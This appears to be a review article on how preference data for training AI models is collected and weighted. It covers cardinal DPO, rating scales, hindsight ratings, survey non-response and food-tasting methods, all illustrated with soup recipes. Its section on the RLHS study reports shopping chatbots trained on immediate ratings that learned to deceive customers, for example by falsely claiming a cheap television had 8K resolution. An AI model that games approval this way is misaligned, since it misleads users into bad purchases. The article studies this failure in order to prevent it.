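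The researchers then changed the penalty in DPO. In ordinary DPO the penalty keeps shrinking as the gap between the implied scores of the chosen and the rejected answer widens, so training always gains by widening it further. In the cardinal version,

penalty = (score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer − stated sum)²

and training aims for a gap equal to the sum. Suppose two pairs of soups both start with a gap of zero. A rater would pay 2 units for the better soup in one pair and 0.1 for the better soup in the other. The penalties are 4 and 0.01, so training concentrates on the large improvement and stops once the gap is right. Before training, the researchers put the sums on a common scale using the spread of each rater's answers, so that a rater who names large sums for everything doesn't dominate.

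Five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, gave more than 25,000 judgements. They reported that naming a sum added roughly 6–10% to the time per item. The sums look sensible in the two examples that the researchers drew at random from the high and low ends. In the high example, the worse answer to a question about data structures was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?", and the rater valued the improvement at 6.34. The low example compared two adequate explanations of the term "nuclear family", and the improvement was valued at 0.13.

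The most direct test used pairs of models that differed on only three requests, so that a rater could judge the models as wholes. Raters first compared the answers and named sums, and then said which whole model they preferred. Each training method could adjust a single dial that blended the two models, and it succeeded if the dial ended up on the side of the preferred model. Over 401 trials, cardinal training succeeded in 90.3% and ordinal training in 83.3%. The two methods disagreed in only 48 trials, of which cardinal training got 44 right and ordinal training 16. (Both counted as right when the rater had no preference.)

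The researchers also used the real judgements to train a full chatbot based on a 7-billion-parameter language model. Arena-Hard is a set of difficult requests on which an automatic judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Measure | Ordinal training | Cardinal training |
|---|---|---|
| Scores the preferred answer higher | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated sum | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, when the answers differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
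| Same, when the answers differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Cardinal training was no better at predicting which answer people preferred, but it did better on the answers they would pay more for and worse on style. Whitfill and Slocum think this is the right trade, since a wrong fact matters more than an awkward sentence in most chatbot answers. It might be a bad trade for a model that writes stories, where style is much of what readers want. But the raters in this study were pricing ordinary chatbot answers, and people asked to price stories would presumably pay for style.

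### How far to trust the prices

The raters never paid the sums they named, so they may have exaggerated. Whitfill and Slocum reply that economists have often found stated and paid sums to be fairly similar. Uniform exaggeration is also harmless, because rescaling removes it, but selective exaggeration would be a problem. For example, raters might name generous sums for safety because that seems responsible, and small sums for jokes they would actually pay to read.

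Each pair used for training had only one rater, so nothing averaged out individual quirks. On a small separate set, raters agreed about 67% of the time. Some raters expressed each improvement as a multiple of a reference improvement instead of a sum of money, and the dataset mixes the two kinds of answer. Rescaling also assumes, only for convenience, that all raters care equally about answer quality overall. The figure of 6–10% extra time comes from raters' own reports and was not timed.

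The test with three requests is the strongest evidence, but the researchers chose its design by piloting several versions and expanding one that looked promising, which tends to make an effect look larger than it is. The results of the full training are weaker. Both models did poorly. They were close to a coin toss at predicting which answer people preferred, and they won only 5.9% and 3.8% of their Arena-Hard comparisons. The researchers give no margins of error for these figures. The outcome also depended heavily on β, the setting that holds a model close to its starting point. With β at 0.01, cardinal training predicted 65% of preferences and ordinal training 50%, but at 0.25 both predicted 34%, which is worse than guessing.

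Cardinal training had a much larger advantage in a simulation that used an existing reward model as the source of true values. Its average score was 50% higher than ordinal training's, and after 2,000 training steps it already scored higher than ordinal training did after 14,000. But the labels were exact differences in value, which no rater can provide, so the result indicates how much perfect cardinal feedback could help.

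Prices may suit food better than they suit chatbot answers, because people are used to deciding what a bowl of soup is worth. A collector could also use another unit in which differences are meaningful, such as the extra minutes of cooking a person would accept to get the better soup. Nobody in these studies tried either approach.

### How steady scores and comparisons are

Developers have mostly avoided numerical scores because they consider them unreliable. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) still gives the usual view that comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable than scores. Recent studies partly support this view and show which faults in scores a collector can correct.

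The main problem with ratings is that people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the average scores of the experts who judged paintings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, so a 3 was above average for one expert and below average for another. One expert gave a 1 or a 5 to 10% of the paintings, and another to 81%. Comparing paintings in pairs improved agreement modestly. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's at 0.78–0.92 when it came from comparisons and 0.71–0.87 when it came from ratings. The eight people who judged captions for *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* also agreed more when they compared than when they rated.

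A person's ratings can be quite consistent over time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had people rate the similarity of two AI answers on a five-point scale, then later rate some pairs again with the order reversed. Their scores moved by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, and never by more than one point. This is only indirect evidence about quality ratings, since similarity may be easier to judge. But if raters are consistent and differ only in how generous they are, a collector can correct for this by subtracting each rater's average score, provided that everyone has rated a comparable mix of outputs.

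Correcting for reviewer strictness matters most when a developer follows scores over time. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) examines scores that human reviewers gave to an AI agent in fortnightly batches. Differences between batches, which include every change in the agent's work, explained 1.4% of the variation in scores. Adding the reviewer's identity raised this to 16.2%. If a lenient reviewer replaces a strict one, the average rises even if the agent hasn't improved. The paper recommends giving part of every batch to two reviewers, keeping at least one reviewer the same across all batches, and estimating how strict each reviewer is before looking for trends.

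A collector needs fixed items that come back regularly to detect a drift that all reviewers share, because comparing overlapping reviewers cannot reveal it. *Who Drifted* (2026) applies this idea to language models used as judges, whose scoring can change without notice when the provider updates them. The judge repeatedly scores a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. If scores fall only on new outputs, the outputs have changed, but if scores on the fixed items move as well, the judge has changed. The method should also work with people judging stories or screen designs, as long as they see the fixed items too rarely to remember their earlier scores.

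Raters' habits also affect comparisons. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, some experts never declared a tie, while another did so in 25.7% of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), raters preferred the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Raters may tend to favour the answer they read last, although stronger models may also have written more of the second answers.

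Raters in the same project both scored the answers and compared them, so we can check how well they agreed under each method. Cohen's kappa measures this agreement, and is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they agree completely. The version used here counts large disagreements for more. *HelpSteer2* (2024) reports a kappa of 0.465 for the raw helpfulness scores and 0.489 for the raw comparisons, which included a judgement of strength. Filtering raised both to around 0.8 or higher. Some of that rise is automatic, because the filters kept the three most similar judgements of each item and dropped the outliers, which for soup may just reflect different tastes.

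Comparisons did pick up finer differences. Raters still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the pairs whose answers had received the same helpfulness score. A five-point scale can't record the difference between two good soups that both deserve a 4.

Style swayed language-model judges less when they scored answers separately than when they compared them in pairs. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers that a judge had rejected, making them sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing the facts. The judge switched to the rewritten answer about 35% of the time when comparing pairs, but the order changed in only 9% of cases when it scored each answer separately. The researchers also gave the judges pairs of equal quality that differed only in style. Judges gave both answers the same score in 85–93% of these pairs, but declared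 a tie in only 2–7% when comparing the two directly.

In a further test, one answer broke a formatting instruction and also sounded assertive. Separate scores still put the correct answer first about as often as before, while the accuracy of direct comparison fell sharply. This makes it less likely that the scores were steady only because they were too coarse to register anything. However, all four judges were open models released in 2024, and the correct answers followed formatting rules that a program could check. In a story, an assertive voice may be part of what makes it good. Tripathi and colleagues recommend separate scoring for tasks such as following instructions, and their results are a reason to try it when a model judges recipes against a list of requirements.

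### Buttons for "slightly better" and "much better"

A simpler way to record strength is to offer more buttons. Wang and colleagues gave raters six, running from "Response 1 is much better" through "better" and "slightly better" to the same three options for Response 2. They left out a tie button because they wanted raters to look closely at small differences instead of avoiding a choice. This contradicts the advice to declare ties by default, and the right choice depends on the purpose. Forcing a choice helps to detect small differences, while allowing ties stops them from counting as much as large ones.

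According to Lambert, most developers then discard the strength of each preference and keep only which answer was preferred. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) notes that merging "slightly better" into "better" loses information. Developers can keep this information in three main ways when fitting a reward model.

**Scaling** multiplies the penalty for each choice by 1, 2 or 3, depending on which button the rater presses. If the reward model scores the rejected soup 1 point higher, the penalty is normally 1.31, but a "much better" vote raises it to 3.94.

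A margin requires a wider gap between the two scores when the preference is stronger. If the reward model already scores the preferred soup 1 point higher, the ordinary penalty is 0.31. A required margin of 3 raises it to 2.13, so training continues to push the scores apart.

With **learned boundaries**, no numbers need to be fixed in advance. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) divides the range of possible score gaps into one segment per button and sets the boundaries between them during training. If "better" ends up covering gaps from 1 to 3, a rater has a 46% chance of choosing it for a soup that leads by 2, and most of the remaining probability falls on the neighbouring buttons.

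On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher, Wang and colleagues got 91.5% both when training only on which answer was better and when adding a margin, and 92.7% with scaling. A model trained on the separate helpfulness scores reached 93.0%, and one trained on those scores first and then on scaled comparisons reached 93.7%. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the feedback matters less than whether training uses the strength it contains.

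Meta used margins for its Llama 2 models, and *Llama 2* (2023) reports that they helped mainly on pairs with a clear difference. Meta later dropped them because the improvement shrank as the data grew, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). *ResponseRank* (2025) found that labelling preferences as "clear" or "slight" gave a gain of only 0.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Buttons for strength of preference may therefore help most in small projects, and projects where each judgement requires someone to cook are usually small.

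Afsharrad and colleagues report larger effects. Learned boundaries reduced the number of errors on RewardBench from 433 to 282, and the average score gap in the wrong direction fell by 87%. Part of that drop may reflect the scale of the scores, since the method also limits how far they can spread. On a second benchmark, the method did not perform best for every combination of model and dataset. When the researchers shifted the labels by one step, the reward model performed almost as well as before because the boundaries shifted too. A common fault, raters saying "much better" where others would say "better", should therefore do little damage.

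The buttons carry information. In a later dataset with similar buttons, Khorasani and colleagues hid one rater's judgement of each pair and kept the cases in which the remaining raters agreed on the better answer. The hidden rater agreed with them in all 2,065 votes where their preferences were strong, and in 96.35% of 3,236 votes where their preferences were slight. This does not establish that the step from "slightly better" to "better" is as large as the one from "better" to "much better", so the buttons are not fully cardinal.

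Buttons also can't distinguish between differences that all get the strongest rating. A lentil soup recipe that leaves out salt and one that includes cashews, despite being written for someone with a nut allergy, may both be rated "much worse" than the alternative. Scaling can make one comparison count at most three times as much as another, but the two prices that Whitfill and Slocum picked out as examples differ by a factor of nearly 50. A collector could use buttons for every pair and also ask for a price, or another quantity with meaningful differences, on a sample that includes plenty of "much better" votes. This would take raters little extra time and show how much the differences behind those votes vary.

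## Asking before or after the user has tried the result

A price or a "much better" button shows how strongly a rater prefers one soup recipe, but a rater who has only read the recipes is still guessing how the soup will turn out. A rating made before trying the result is a foresight rating. A hindsight rating is made once the rater knows how it turned out. How much the two differ depends on how much of the result's quality is visible beforehand.

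### What people can judge, and when

Economists classify goods by when a buyer can judge them. Phillip Nelson separated search goods from experience goods in 1970, and Darby and Karni added credence goods in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (1973). *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good, because a buyer can inspect them in the shop, and wine as an experience good, because the buyer has to drink it to judge it. Credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatments, are hard to judge even after the buyer has received them.

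The last term has two meanings. Sometimes the buyer can't observe the quality at all. For example, nobody can taste whether a tuna came from a dolphin-friendly boat. In other cases the buyer sees the result but can't tell whether they needed what they got. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, describe a mechanic who replaces the engine of a car that needs only a small adjustment. The car runs either way, so the driver notices no difference. They also cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

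By this classification, a picture is mostly a search good, a recipe is an experience good and a diet plan is a credence good. But each has some qualities of all three kinds, and *The Economics of Consumer Information Acquisition* (1980) recommends applying the terms to attributes instead of whole goods.

| Artefact | Visible beforehand | Clear after use | May never become clear |
|---|---|---|---|
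| Picture for a wall | Colours, composition | Whether it still pleases after a month | Whether another picture would have pleased more |
| Lentil soup recipe | Ingredients, stated time, clarity of the steps | Taste, texture, real cooking time | Whether eating it often improves health |
| Diet plan | Permitted foods, cost | Hunger, weight after three months | Whether a milder plan would have worked as well |

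A collector can sort questions in the same way. People can say whether a recipe's steps are clear after only reading it, but they have to cook it to say whether the lentils softened in time. For questions in the last column, even a rating given after the user has tried the result is not enough. Someone who loses four kilos on a needlessly strict diet will probably rate it highly. To find out whether a milder plan works as well, a developer would have to assign the two plans to people at random and compare the results.

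### Rewarding a promise

When someone reads two recipes and picks one, the choice shows which recipe looks better. Suppose one recipe describes a silky soup that takes 25 minutes. Readers think it has a 90% chance of working, but it works only 40% of the time. The other recipe lists 45 minutes for the lentils, and longer if they are old. Readers give it a 70% chance, which is correct. If readers care only about whether the soup turns out well, they will pick the first recipe, even though the second is more likely to work.

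A preference pair from these readers trains the model to write the 25-minute version. Training on foresight ratings rewards anything that raises expectations. The model can raise them by writing a recipe that works more often, or by changing only the wording so that the recipe sounds as if it will.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) showed this happening with chatbots that give shopping advice. It defines a foresight rating as the value a person expects given what they believe after talking to the chatbot. Because the chatbot influences those beliefs, it can raise the rating without improving the outcome. A hindsight rating depends on what happened after the person acted on the advice, and the chatbot can't change that with a more attractive description.

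### Simulated outcomes

Waiting for real outcomes is slow, and deliberately exposing people to bad advice raises ethical problems, so Liang and colleagues simulated the outcomes. In each scenario, a customer had one firm requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and three products to choose from. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, but the customer had to ask it about the features.

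A larger language model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, simulated the customer. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, decided what to buy from each, and judged which shop had served it better. For foresight training it judged right after the conversations, while for hindsight training it was first told whether the products it had bought met the requirement. The researchers collected 11,000 of these comparisons for each type of advice and used them to train small chatbots, some with DPO and some with a reward model.

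They also scored what the customer got. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the required feature scored −1. A suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid. In one test, the customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Two had it, at $1,438 and $1,860, and the listing for a third, at $1,010, didn't mention resolution. Buying the $1,860 set would have scored 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate ratings told the customer that the $1,010 set had 8K, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight ratings recommended the $1,438 set, which scored 1.

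As training on immediate ratings continued, satisfaction rose and real value fell. With a 7-billion-parameter chatbot and a reward model, satisfaction ended at about 4.9 out of 5, but real value averaged −0.71, worse than buying nothing. With hindsight training, satisfaction was about 3.8 and real value was 0.18. A developer who looked only at satisfaction would have chosen the chatbot that misled its customers. The pattern was the same for restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

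The simulated outcomes did not have to be very accurate. When the researchers replaced the large simulator with the small chatbot's own model, real value fell only from 0.18 to 0.12. They explain that a simulator that doesn't see the conversation makes errors unrelated to what the chatbot said, so the chatbot gains nothing by exaggerating.

### The study with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then tested two trained chatbots on 200 people recruited online. They randomly assigned each person one of ten shopping scenarios and one of the chatbots. Participants could ask about the required feature or the price, and saw replies the chatbot had generated in advance. They then decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers learned whether the product met the requirement, and everyone rated the service again. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the researchers counted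 a return as regret.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly equal and slightly favoured the worse chatbot, so collecting more of them would not have helped. For the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, individual customers' satisfaction on the spot did not correlate significantly with how well they had been served, though it did for the other chatbot. Anyone who collects both immediate and later ratings can use the difference between them as a warning sign. The difference was about 1.1 points for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and almost zero for the other.

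The effect probably runs in the same direction for recipes, but its size may differ. Participants read a single line of text telling them whether the television had 8K resolution, whereas a cook may find a soup only slightly disappointing and blame the lentils rather than the recipe. The participants also didn't take a television home and experience the result of their choice. Both chatbots were small, with 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might mislead people less, or do it more skilfully.

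The training also used a language model's judgements in place of people's. To check them, the researchers had 30 people judge each of ten scenarios, and the majority agreed with the model in all ten. The model's purchases matched people's 95% of the time. These results are encouraging, but ten scenarios is a small sample, and predicting whether someone will be annoyed about a missing feature is easier than predicting whether they will like a soup.

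Hindsight ratings also miss some errors, because users learn only about the option they chose. In one of the failures in the paper, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight recommended one for $950 and called it the only suitable option, although another with adjustable racks cost $770. The customer bought the expensive one, found that the racks did adjust, and had no reason to complain. People who bought nothing could not discover that they had turned down a good product. Similarly, someone who enjoys their soup doesn't know how the other recipe would have turned out.

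### Recipe studies in which nobody cooked

Researchers who build recipe generators often ask people to judge only the text. *Cooking Up Creativity* (Mizrahi, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested a program that merges two recipes into a new one. For example, it combined a broccoli salad and a burrito into a tortilla filled with cheese, broccoli, strawberries and pistachios. The researchers recruited 48 people online, screening them for how often they cooked and how comfortable they were adjusting recipes, and asked them to compare the program's recipes with GPT-4o's. Raters made most of their judgements from short summaries, though they could open the full recipe. Five people rated each recipe on eight questions about whether it made sense, how novel it was and how appealing it was.

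When both systems had to combine the same pairs of dishes, 80% of the program's recipes counted as valuable based on raters' answers, compared with 82% of GPT-4o's. When both could invent anything, the figures were 85% and 98%. Among the valuable recipes, the program's scored higher for novelty than GPT-4o's, with 3.5 against 3.1 in the first test and 3.6 against 3.1 in the second.

The novelty scores are more trustworthy than the value scores, because an experienced cook can tell from reading a recipe that strawberries are unusual in a burrito. The value scores depended partly on whether people would "want to taste it" if a cook followed the recipe, so raters had to predict other people's appetite for a dish nobody had made. Even a correct prediction would show only that people would try the dish, not that they would like it.

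Ottoborgo, Rege Cambrin and Garza (2026), in *Losses that Cook*, studied the different problem of recipes with missing ingredients or impossible quantities. They trained a small model with extra penalties for errors in ingredients and other important details, and compared its recipes with those of the same model after ordinary training. A home cook, a pastry chef and a baker with restaurant experience judged 64 pairs of recipes for pasta, rice and sandwiches. The judges preferred the penalized model's recipe in 62% of judgements and the ordinary model's in 11%, and called the rest ties. They found 15 errors in the penalized model's recipes and 46 in the ordinary model's. Missing ingredients fell from 14 to 3, but timing errors rose from 3 to 7.

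The raters had to imagine a home cook following each recipe, and their instructions said "Please do not cook from these recipes as they are", since some might be unsafe. This is a sensible way to find errors that a professional can see on the page, but it can't show that the remaining recipes work. Some of the paper's examples show how easily readers can miss a mistake that anyone who cooked the dish would probably notice. The researchers added 235 cooking questions that people had written or checked, to teach the model about quantities. One example doubles a carbonara from two servings to four by doubling the pasta but leaving the cheese, egg yolks and cured pork unchanged. Another recommends 400 grams of spaghetti for two people, twice the amount in the first example.

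### Predicting what tasters will like

If a language model could predict taste from a recipe, developers could simulate the outcome of cooking as Liang and colleagues simulated the outcome of shopping. In *What Can Large Language Models Do for Sustainable Food?*, Thomas, Yee and colleagues (2025) tested such predictions against tasting-panel data on 41 plant-based products, mostly meat substitutes, each evaluated at least 100 times by Americans who eat meat. Six language models read the ingredients and nutritional information of two products and predicted which one tasters had rated higher for overall satisfaction, saltiness, juiciness or one of four other qualities. The researchers used only the 495 pairs with a statistically significant difference in ratings.

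They also compared the models with simple rules based on the nutritional label. The rule for predicting overall satisfaction, for example, was to pick the product with more fat and salt. Two further tests used recipes, one with ratings from Food.com and the other with orders from an online menu for an imaginary restaurant.

| What the models predicted | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Tasters' overall satisfaction | 64% correct | 73%, more fat and salt |
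| All seven qualities in the tasting | 64% correct | 67%, rules from the label |
| Recipe ratings on Food.com | 64% correct | 50%, guessing |
| Orders from the imaginary restaurant | 73% correct | 50%, guessing |

No model predicted overall satisfaction better than the fat-and-salt rule, and three of the six did worse than chance. On the quarter of pairs with the largest differences in satisfaction, the model that was best overall was right 81% of the time and the rule 86%. The models did best at predicting orders from the imaginary restaurant, where people chose from descriptions without eating anything. The tests used different foods, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but they fit the idea that a model trained on text is better at predicting which dish will sound good than which will taste good.

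Lentil soup poses a further problem because, on the Food.com pairs, the models were least accurate when both dishes were vegetarian, and they chose the meat dish too often when only one was. Thomas and colleagues conclude that regular tastings by people remain necessary. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may predict better. A developer who wants to use a model to predict which dish people will prefer can check it against a few dozen of their own past tastings, and should test a simple rule based on fat and salt on the same tastings for comparison.

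The same paper also reports a more favourable result, based on predictions. Twenty food scientists read suggestions for improving plant-based products and estimated that those from a language model would save them 45% of their time, compared with 22% for those from a fellow scientist. The researchers did not make the improved products, so nobody knows whether the suggestions would work.

### Asking after dinner

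A thumbs-up button under a freshly written recipe collects another foresight rating. To collect hindsight ratings, a developer has to contact people after they have cooked, using a procedure such as this:

1. Save the exact recipe the person received, along with their request, the date and the version of the model. By the time the answer arrives, the developer may have retrained the model, and the person may have asked for three other soups.
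2. Ask immediately how good they expect the soup to be, and when they plan to cook it. The first answer makes it possible to measure the gap between expectation and result.
3. Send the questions on the evening of the planned meal, and one reminder two days later. Offer "I haven't cooked it yet" as an answer, and ask those people again the following week.
4. Ask what happened before asking for a rating. Did they finish the soup, how long did it take, and did they eat it?
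5. Ask what they changed. If a recipe has too little water and the cook adds 300 millilitres, the soup may deserve a 5, but training on that 5 would reward the mistake. Mizrahi and colleagues asked about each recipe's appeal as written and again after any necessary corrections, and the same pair of questions would work here.
6. Record an abandoned soup as a failure, even if the person gives no rating. Any reward for replying should be the same for good and bad results.

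One evening is long enough to wait before asking about a soup. A diet plan takes longer, and Liang and colleagues prove a result that helps to decide how long. Suppose each day counts for 90% as much as the day before. After N days, what the rater hasn't yet seen can change the comparison by at most 0.9^(N+1) of the largest possible difference. That limit is 43% after a week and 4% after 30 days. The calculation doesn't suit a diet whose main benefit comes ten years later, because it gives later days less weight.

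### People who never reply

Some people will cook the soup and ignore every message. If they are like the people who reply, the developer loses only precision. At a reply rate of 40%, for example, 250 people must cook the soup to produce 100 ratings. But if people whose soup failed are less likely to reply, the ratings will be too high, and the wrong recipe may rank first.

Suppose 200 people cook each of two recipes. When recipe A fails, the lentils stay hard, and most cooks order a pizza and forget about the survey. Recipe B's failures only make the soup bland, and cooks are as willing to report a bland soup as a good one.

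| | Recipe A | Recipe B |
|---|---|---|
| Soups that turned out well | 120 of 200 (60%) | 150 of 200 (75%) |
| Replies after a good soup | 60 | 75 |
| Soups that failed | 80 | 50 |
| Replies after a failure | 8 | 25 |
| Success rate among replies | 88% | 75% |

Recipe B is better by 15 percentage points, but recipe A appears better by 13. Sending both recipes to ten times as many people would produce the same error and make the wrong result look more certain.

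A developer who sees only the replies can still calculate the lowest and highest possible success rates. For recipe A, 132 of the 200 people didn't reply. If all their soups failed, the success rate is 60 out of 200, or 30%, and if all of them succeeded, it is 96%. For recipe B, the range is 38% to 88%. This falls entirely within recipe A's range, so the replies alone don't show which recipe is better.

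The best remedy is to choose some of the silent people at random and try much harder to reach them, for instance by telephoning or offering more money. Suppose the developer reaches 44 of the 132 for recipe A and 40 of the 100 for recipe B, and 20 and 30 of them, respectively, report a good soup. Scaling these results up to all the silent people gives 60 more successes for A and 75 more for B, which recovers the true rates of 60% and 75%. In practice, chance would typically shift these estimates by about 4 points for A and 3 for B, and some people would still not answer.

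Giving more weight to groups that reply less often, such as beginners, takes less effort but corrects less of the bias. It works only if, within each group, people whose soup failed reply as often as people whose soup turned out well, and in this example they don't. A supervised tasting avoids the problem because everyone who eats the soup is there to answer.

A developer needs to count people who never cook the recipe separately, because a recipe's description affects who cooks it and then rates it. A dull description may put off everyone except people who love lentils, who then rate the soup highly, while an exciting one may attract people who are harder to please. To compare the soups fairly, a developer can randomly assign the recipes to people who have already agreed to cook whatever they receive.

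Delay can also bias a comparison between an old version and a new one. If successful cooks reply the same evening and disappointed ones reply only after a reminder, a recipe sent yesterday will look better than an equally good one sent last month. Counting only the replies that arrive within a fixed period, say ten days after each recipe is sent, makes the comparison fair.

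## Running a tasting or practical test

A supervised tasting collects answers from nearly everyone who eats, and everyone gets soup from the same pot. But ratings depend on what people tasted just before, which bowl came first and what they know about the recipe. Food companies have dealt with these effects for decades, and their methods work just as well when a language model wrote the recipe.

### Setting up the tasting

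Suppose a developer wants to compare four lentil soups, A to D, from a recipe model.

1. Cook the soups alike. Use the same brand of lentils and stock, weigh everything, and serve each soup at the same temperature after the same wait. Write down what the cook did, including any decision the recipe left open.
2. Hide the source. Label the bowls with random three-digit numbers, because "A" and "1" suggest quality. Ideally, the person serving doesn't know which soup is which either.
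3. Vary the order. Give a quarter of the tasters each of the orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB. Every soup then appears once in every position and comes directly after each of the others once.
4. Serve everyone a control sample first. This is a fixed reference soup that appears at every session.
5. Keep the portions small and few. Six is a reasonable maximum for something as filling as soup. With eight soups to test, each person can try the control and a different set of four.
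6. Ask for overall liking first and details afterwards.
7. Have people write down their scores before anyone talks.

The *Standard Guide for Two-Sample Acceptance and Preference Testing With Consumers* (2015), from the international standards organisation ASTM, explains that asking about details before asking for an overall rating tends to lower that rating, possibly because people start noticing faults they would otherwise have ignored. The guide also strongly discourages using employees as tasters and rules out anyone who worked on the product.

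The same steps work for testing a screen design, with the current screen as the control. Order matters even more there, because people learn the task on the first screen and finish it faster on the second. If this learning effect is large, each screen needs its own group of users.

### Why every session needs a control

People like a food less when they taste it alongside better ones, and more alongside worse ones. *Hedonic scaling* (Lim, 2011) reviews the evidence for this contrast effect, which the psychologist Gustav Fechner described in the nineteenth century. In one experiment, people rated the same soft drinks as sweeter when most of the other drinks contained little sugar.

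Balancing the serving order cancels out contrasts between neighbouring samples, but not the effect of the whole set. If three of the four soups are bland, a mildly spiced fourth will seem lively in any order. Lim concludes that a difference between ratings from two sessions means little unless the context was the same in both.

Serving the same control soup at every session partly corrects for differences between sessions. For example, a cumin soup might average 6.2 out of 9 on a cold evening, when the control averages 5.2. On a warm evening a week later, a coconut soup might average 5.8 and the control 4.4. The cumin soup has the higher raw score, but it beat the control by only 1.0, while the coconut soup beat it by 1.4. The correction assumes that the weather affected both soups equally, and it adds the control's random error.

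Direct comparison with a reference also seems to make ratings steadier. In *Complementary evaluation approaches for sensory acceptance* (2025), 180 people rated six varieties of cucumber, judging each variety alone and against a reference sample. Serving order shifted the stand-alone ratings, especially among people who scored low on a test of reflective thinking, but not the ratings against the reference. Kim, van Hout and colleagues found a similar pattern with skin lotions in *Degree of satisfaction-difference (DOSD) method for measuring consumer acceptance* (2018). They put the same two lotions into two different sets. Less reflective participants gave inconsistent results across the sets with stand-alone ratings, but reproducible ones when rating against a fixed reference. More reflective participants were consistent with both methods.

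### Which question to ask

| Question | What it shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these two do you prefer? | Which soup more people choose | Both soups may be bad |
| How much do you like it, from 1 to 9? | Whether people like the soup, and roughly how much | People use the scale differently |
| Is the salt too low, just about right or too high? | Which way to change an ingredient | Covers only what the developer thought to ask |
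| Which of these words describe it? | What people noticed | Doesn't show whether they minded |

A paired preference test is quick and easy to analyse. *Guidelines for Consumer Testing*, from ESN, a network of sensory research institutes, recommends 80–100 people for it. The Australian Wine Research Institute (AWRI) gives seven tasters as the minimum for a statistically significant result. With seven, the vote has to be unanimous. If the wines were equally good, a unanimous vote would happen by luck 1.6% of the time, and a split of six to one or wider 12.5% of the time.

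People can also report a preference between two identical samples. In *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options* (2008), Kim, Lee and colleagues served people pairs of identical crisps, orange juices and cookies. Most people reported a preference even though they could have answered "no preference". Liking scales produced slightly fewer of these false preferences. A developer can include one identical pair in a tasting to see how often people report a false preference.

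The nine-point liking scale runs from "dislike extremely" through "neither like nor dislike" to "like extremely". Researchers working for the US Army began developing it in 1947 because paired comparisons were too cumbersome. According to Lim, later research found that the labels are not evenly spaced, and people tend to avoid the two ends, so the scale often works like a seven-point one. Its averages therefore only roughly measure how much more tasters like one soup than another. Unlike a paired test, though, the scale can show that tasters dislike both soups.

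Side-by-side choice and rating seem about equally good at detecting a difference. In *Implicit and Explicit Consumer Perceptions of Cashews*, 80 people compared two brands of cashews using both methods. They preferred one brand by 52 to 28 (p ≈ 0.01), and the same brand scored higher for overall liking (p = 0.017). In *How to construct individual preference scales*, people judged four samples of meat in pairs and then on a 15-centimetre line, and the overall results were basically the same. *Systematic Comparison of Hedonic Ranking and Rating Methods Demonstrates Few Practical Differences* (Kozak and Cliff, 2013) compared rankings with ratings from the same people for yogurts and apples. The correlations between the two ranged from 0.33 to 0.84, so some people's answers depended on the method.

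The number of tasters matters more than the choice between these methods. In an ASTM example, a test needs 130 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a half-point difference when ratings have a standard deviation of 1 point. That figure is consistent with two separate groups of about 65, each tasting one soup. If the same people taste both soups and their two ratings are moderately correlated (0.5), about 34 people are enough. Showing that two soups are equally good takes 200–500 people by ASTM's estimate, so a small test that finds no difference isn't enough.

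"Just about right" questions suggest what to change. *Sensory Analysis for Cow Milk Product Development Using High Pressure Processing* describes the usual analysis, which compares how much people liked the product overall if they found an attribute right with how much they liked it if they found the attribute too weak or too strong. Suppose 55 of 100 tasters find the salt just right and give the soup 6.6 on average, while 40 find it too low and give the soup 5.3, a drop of 1.3 points. Ten of the 100 find the soup too thick, with a drop of 2 points. Multiplying each drop by the share of people affected gives 0.52 for salt and 0.20 for thickness, so the cook should try more salt first. The calculation doesn't prove that too little salt caused the drop, because people who dislike a soup may look for reasons afterwards.

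### Six burgers and a list of words

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence creates delicious, sustainable, and nutritious burgers*, Tac, Gardner and Kuhl (2026) supplemented tasters' ratings with a list of descriptive words. They trained a model on 2,216 burger recipes from Food.com, generated a million new ones and selected five to cook. Two with common combinations of ingredients were meant to be delicious, two with mushrooms were meant to be sustainable, and a bean burger was chosen for nutrition. At a restaurant in San Francisco, 101 volunteers ate these and a Big Mac without knowing which was which. They rated overall liking, flavour and texture from 1 to 7, and ticked any of 27 words and phrases that applied.

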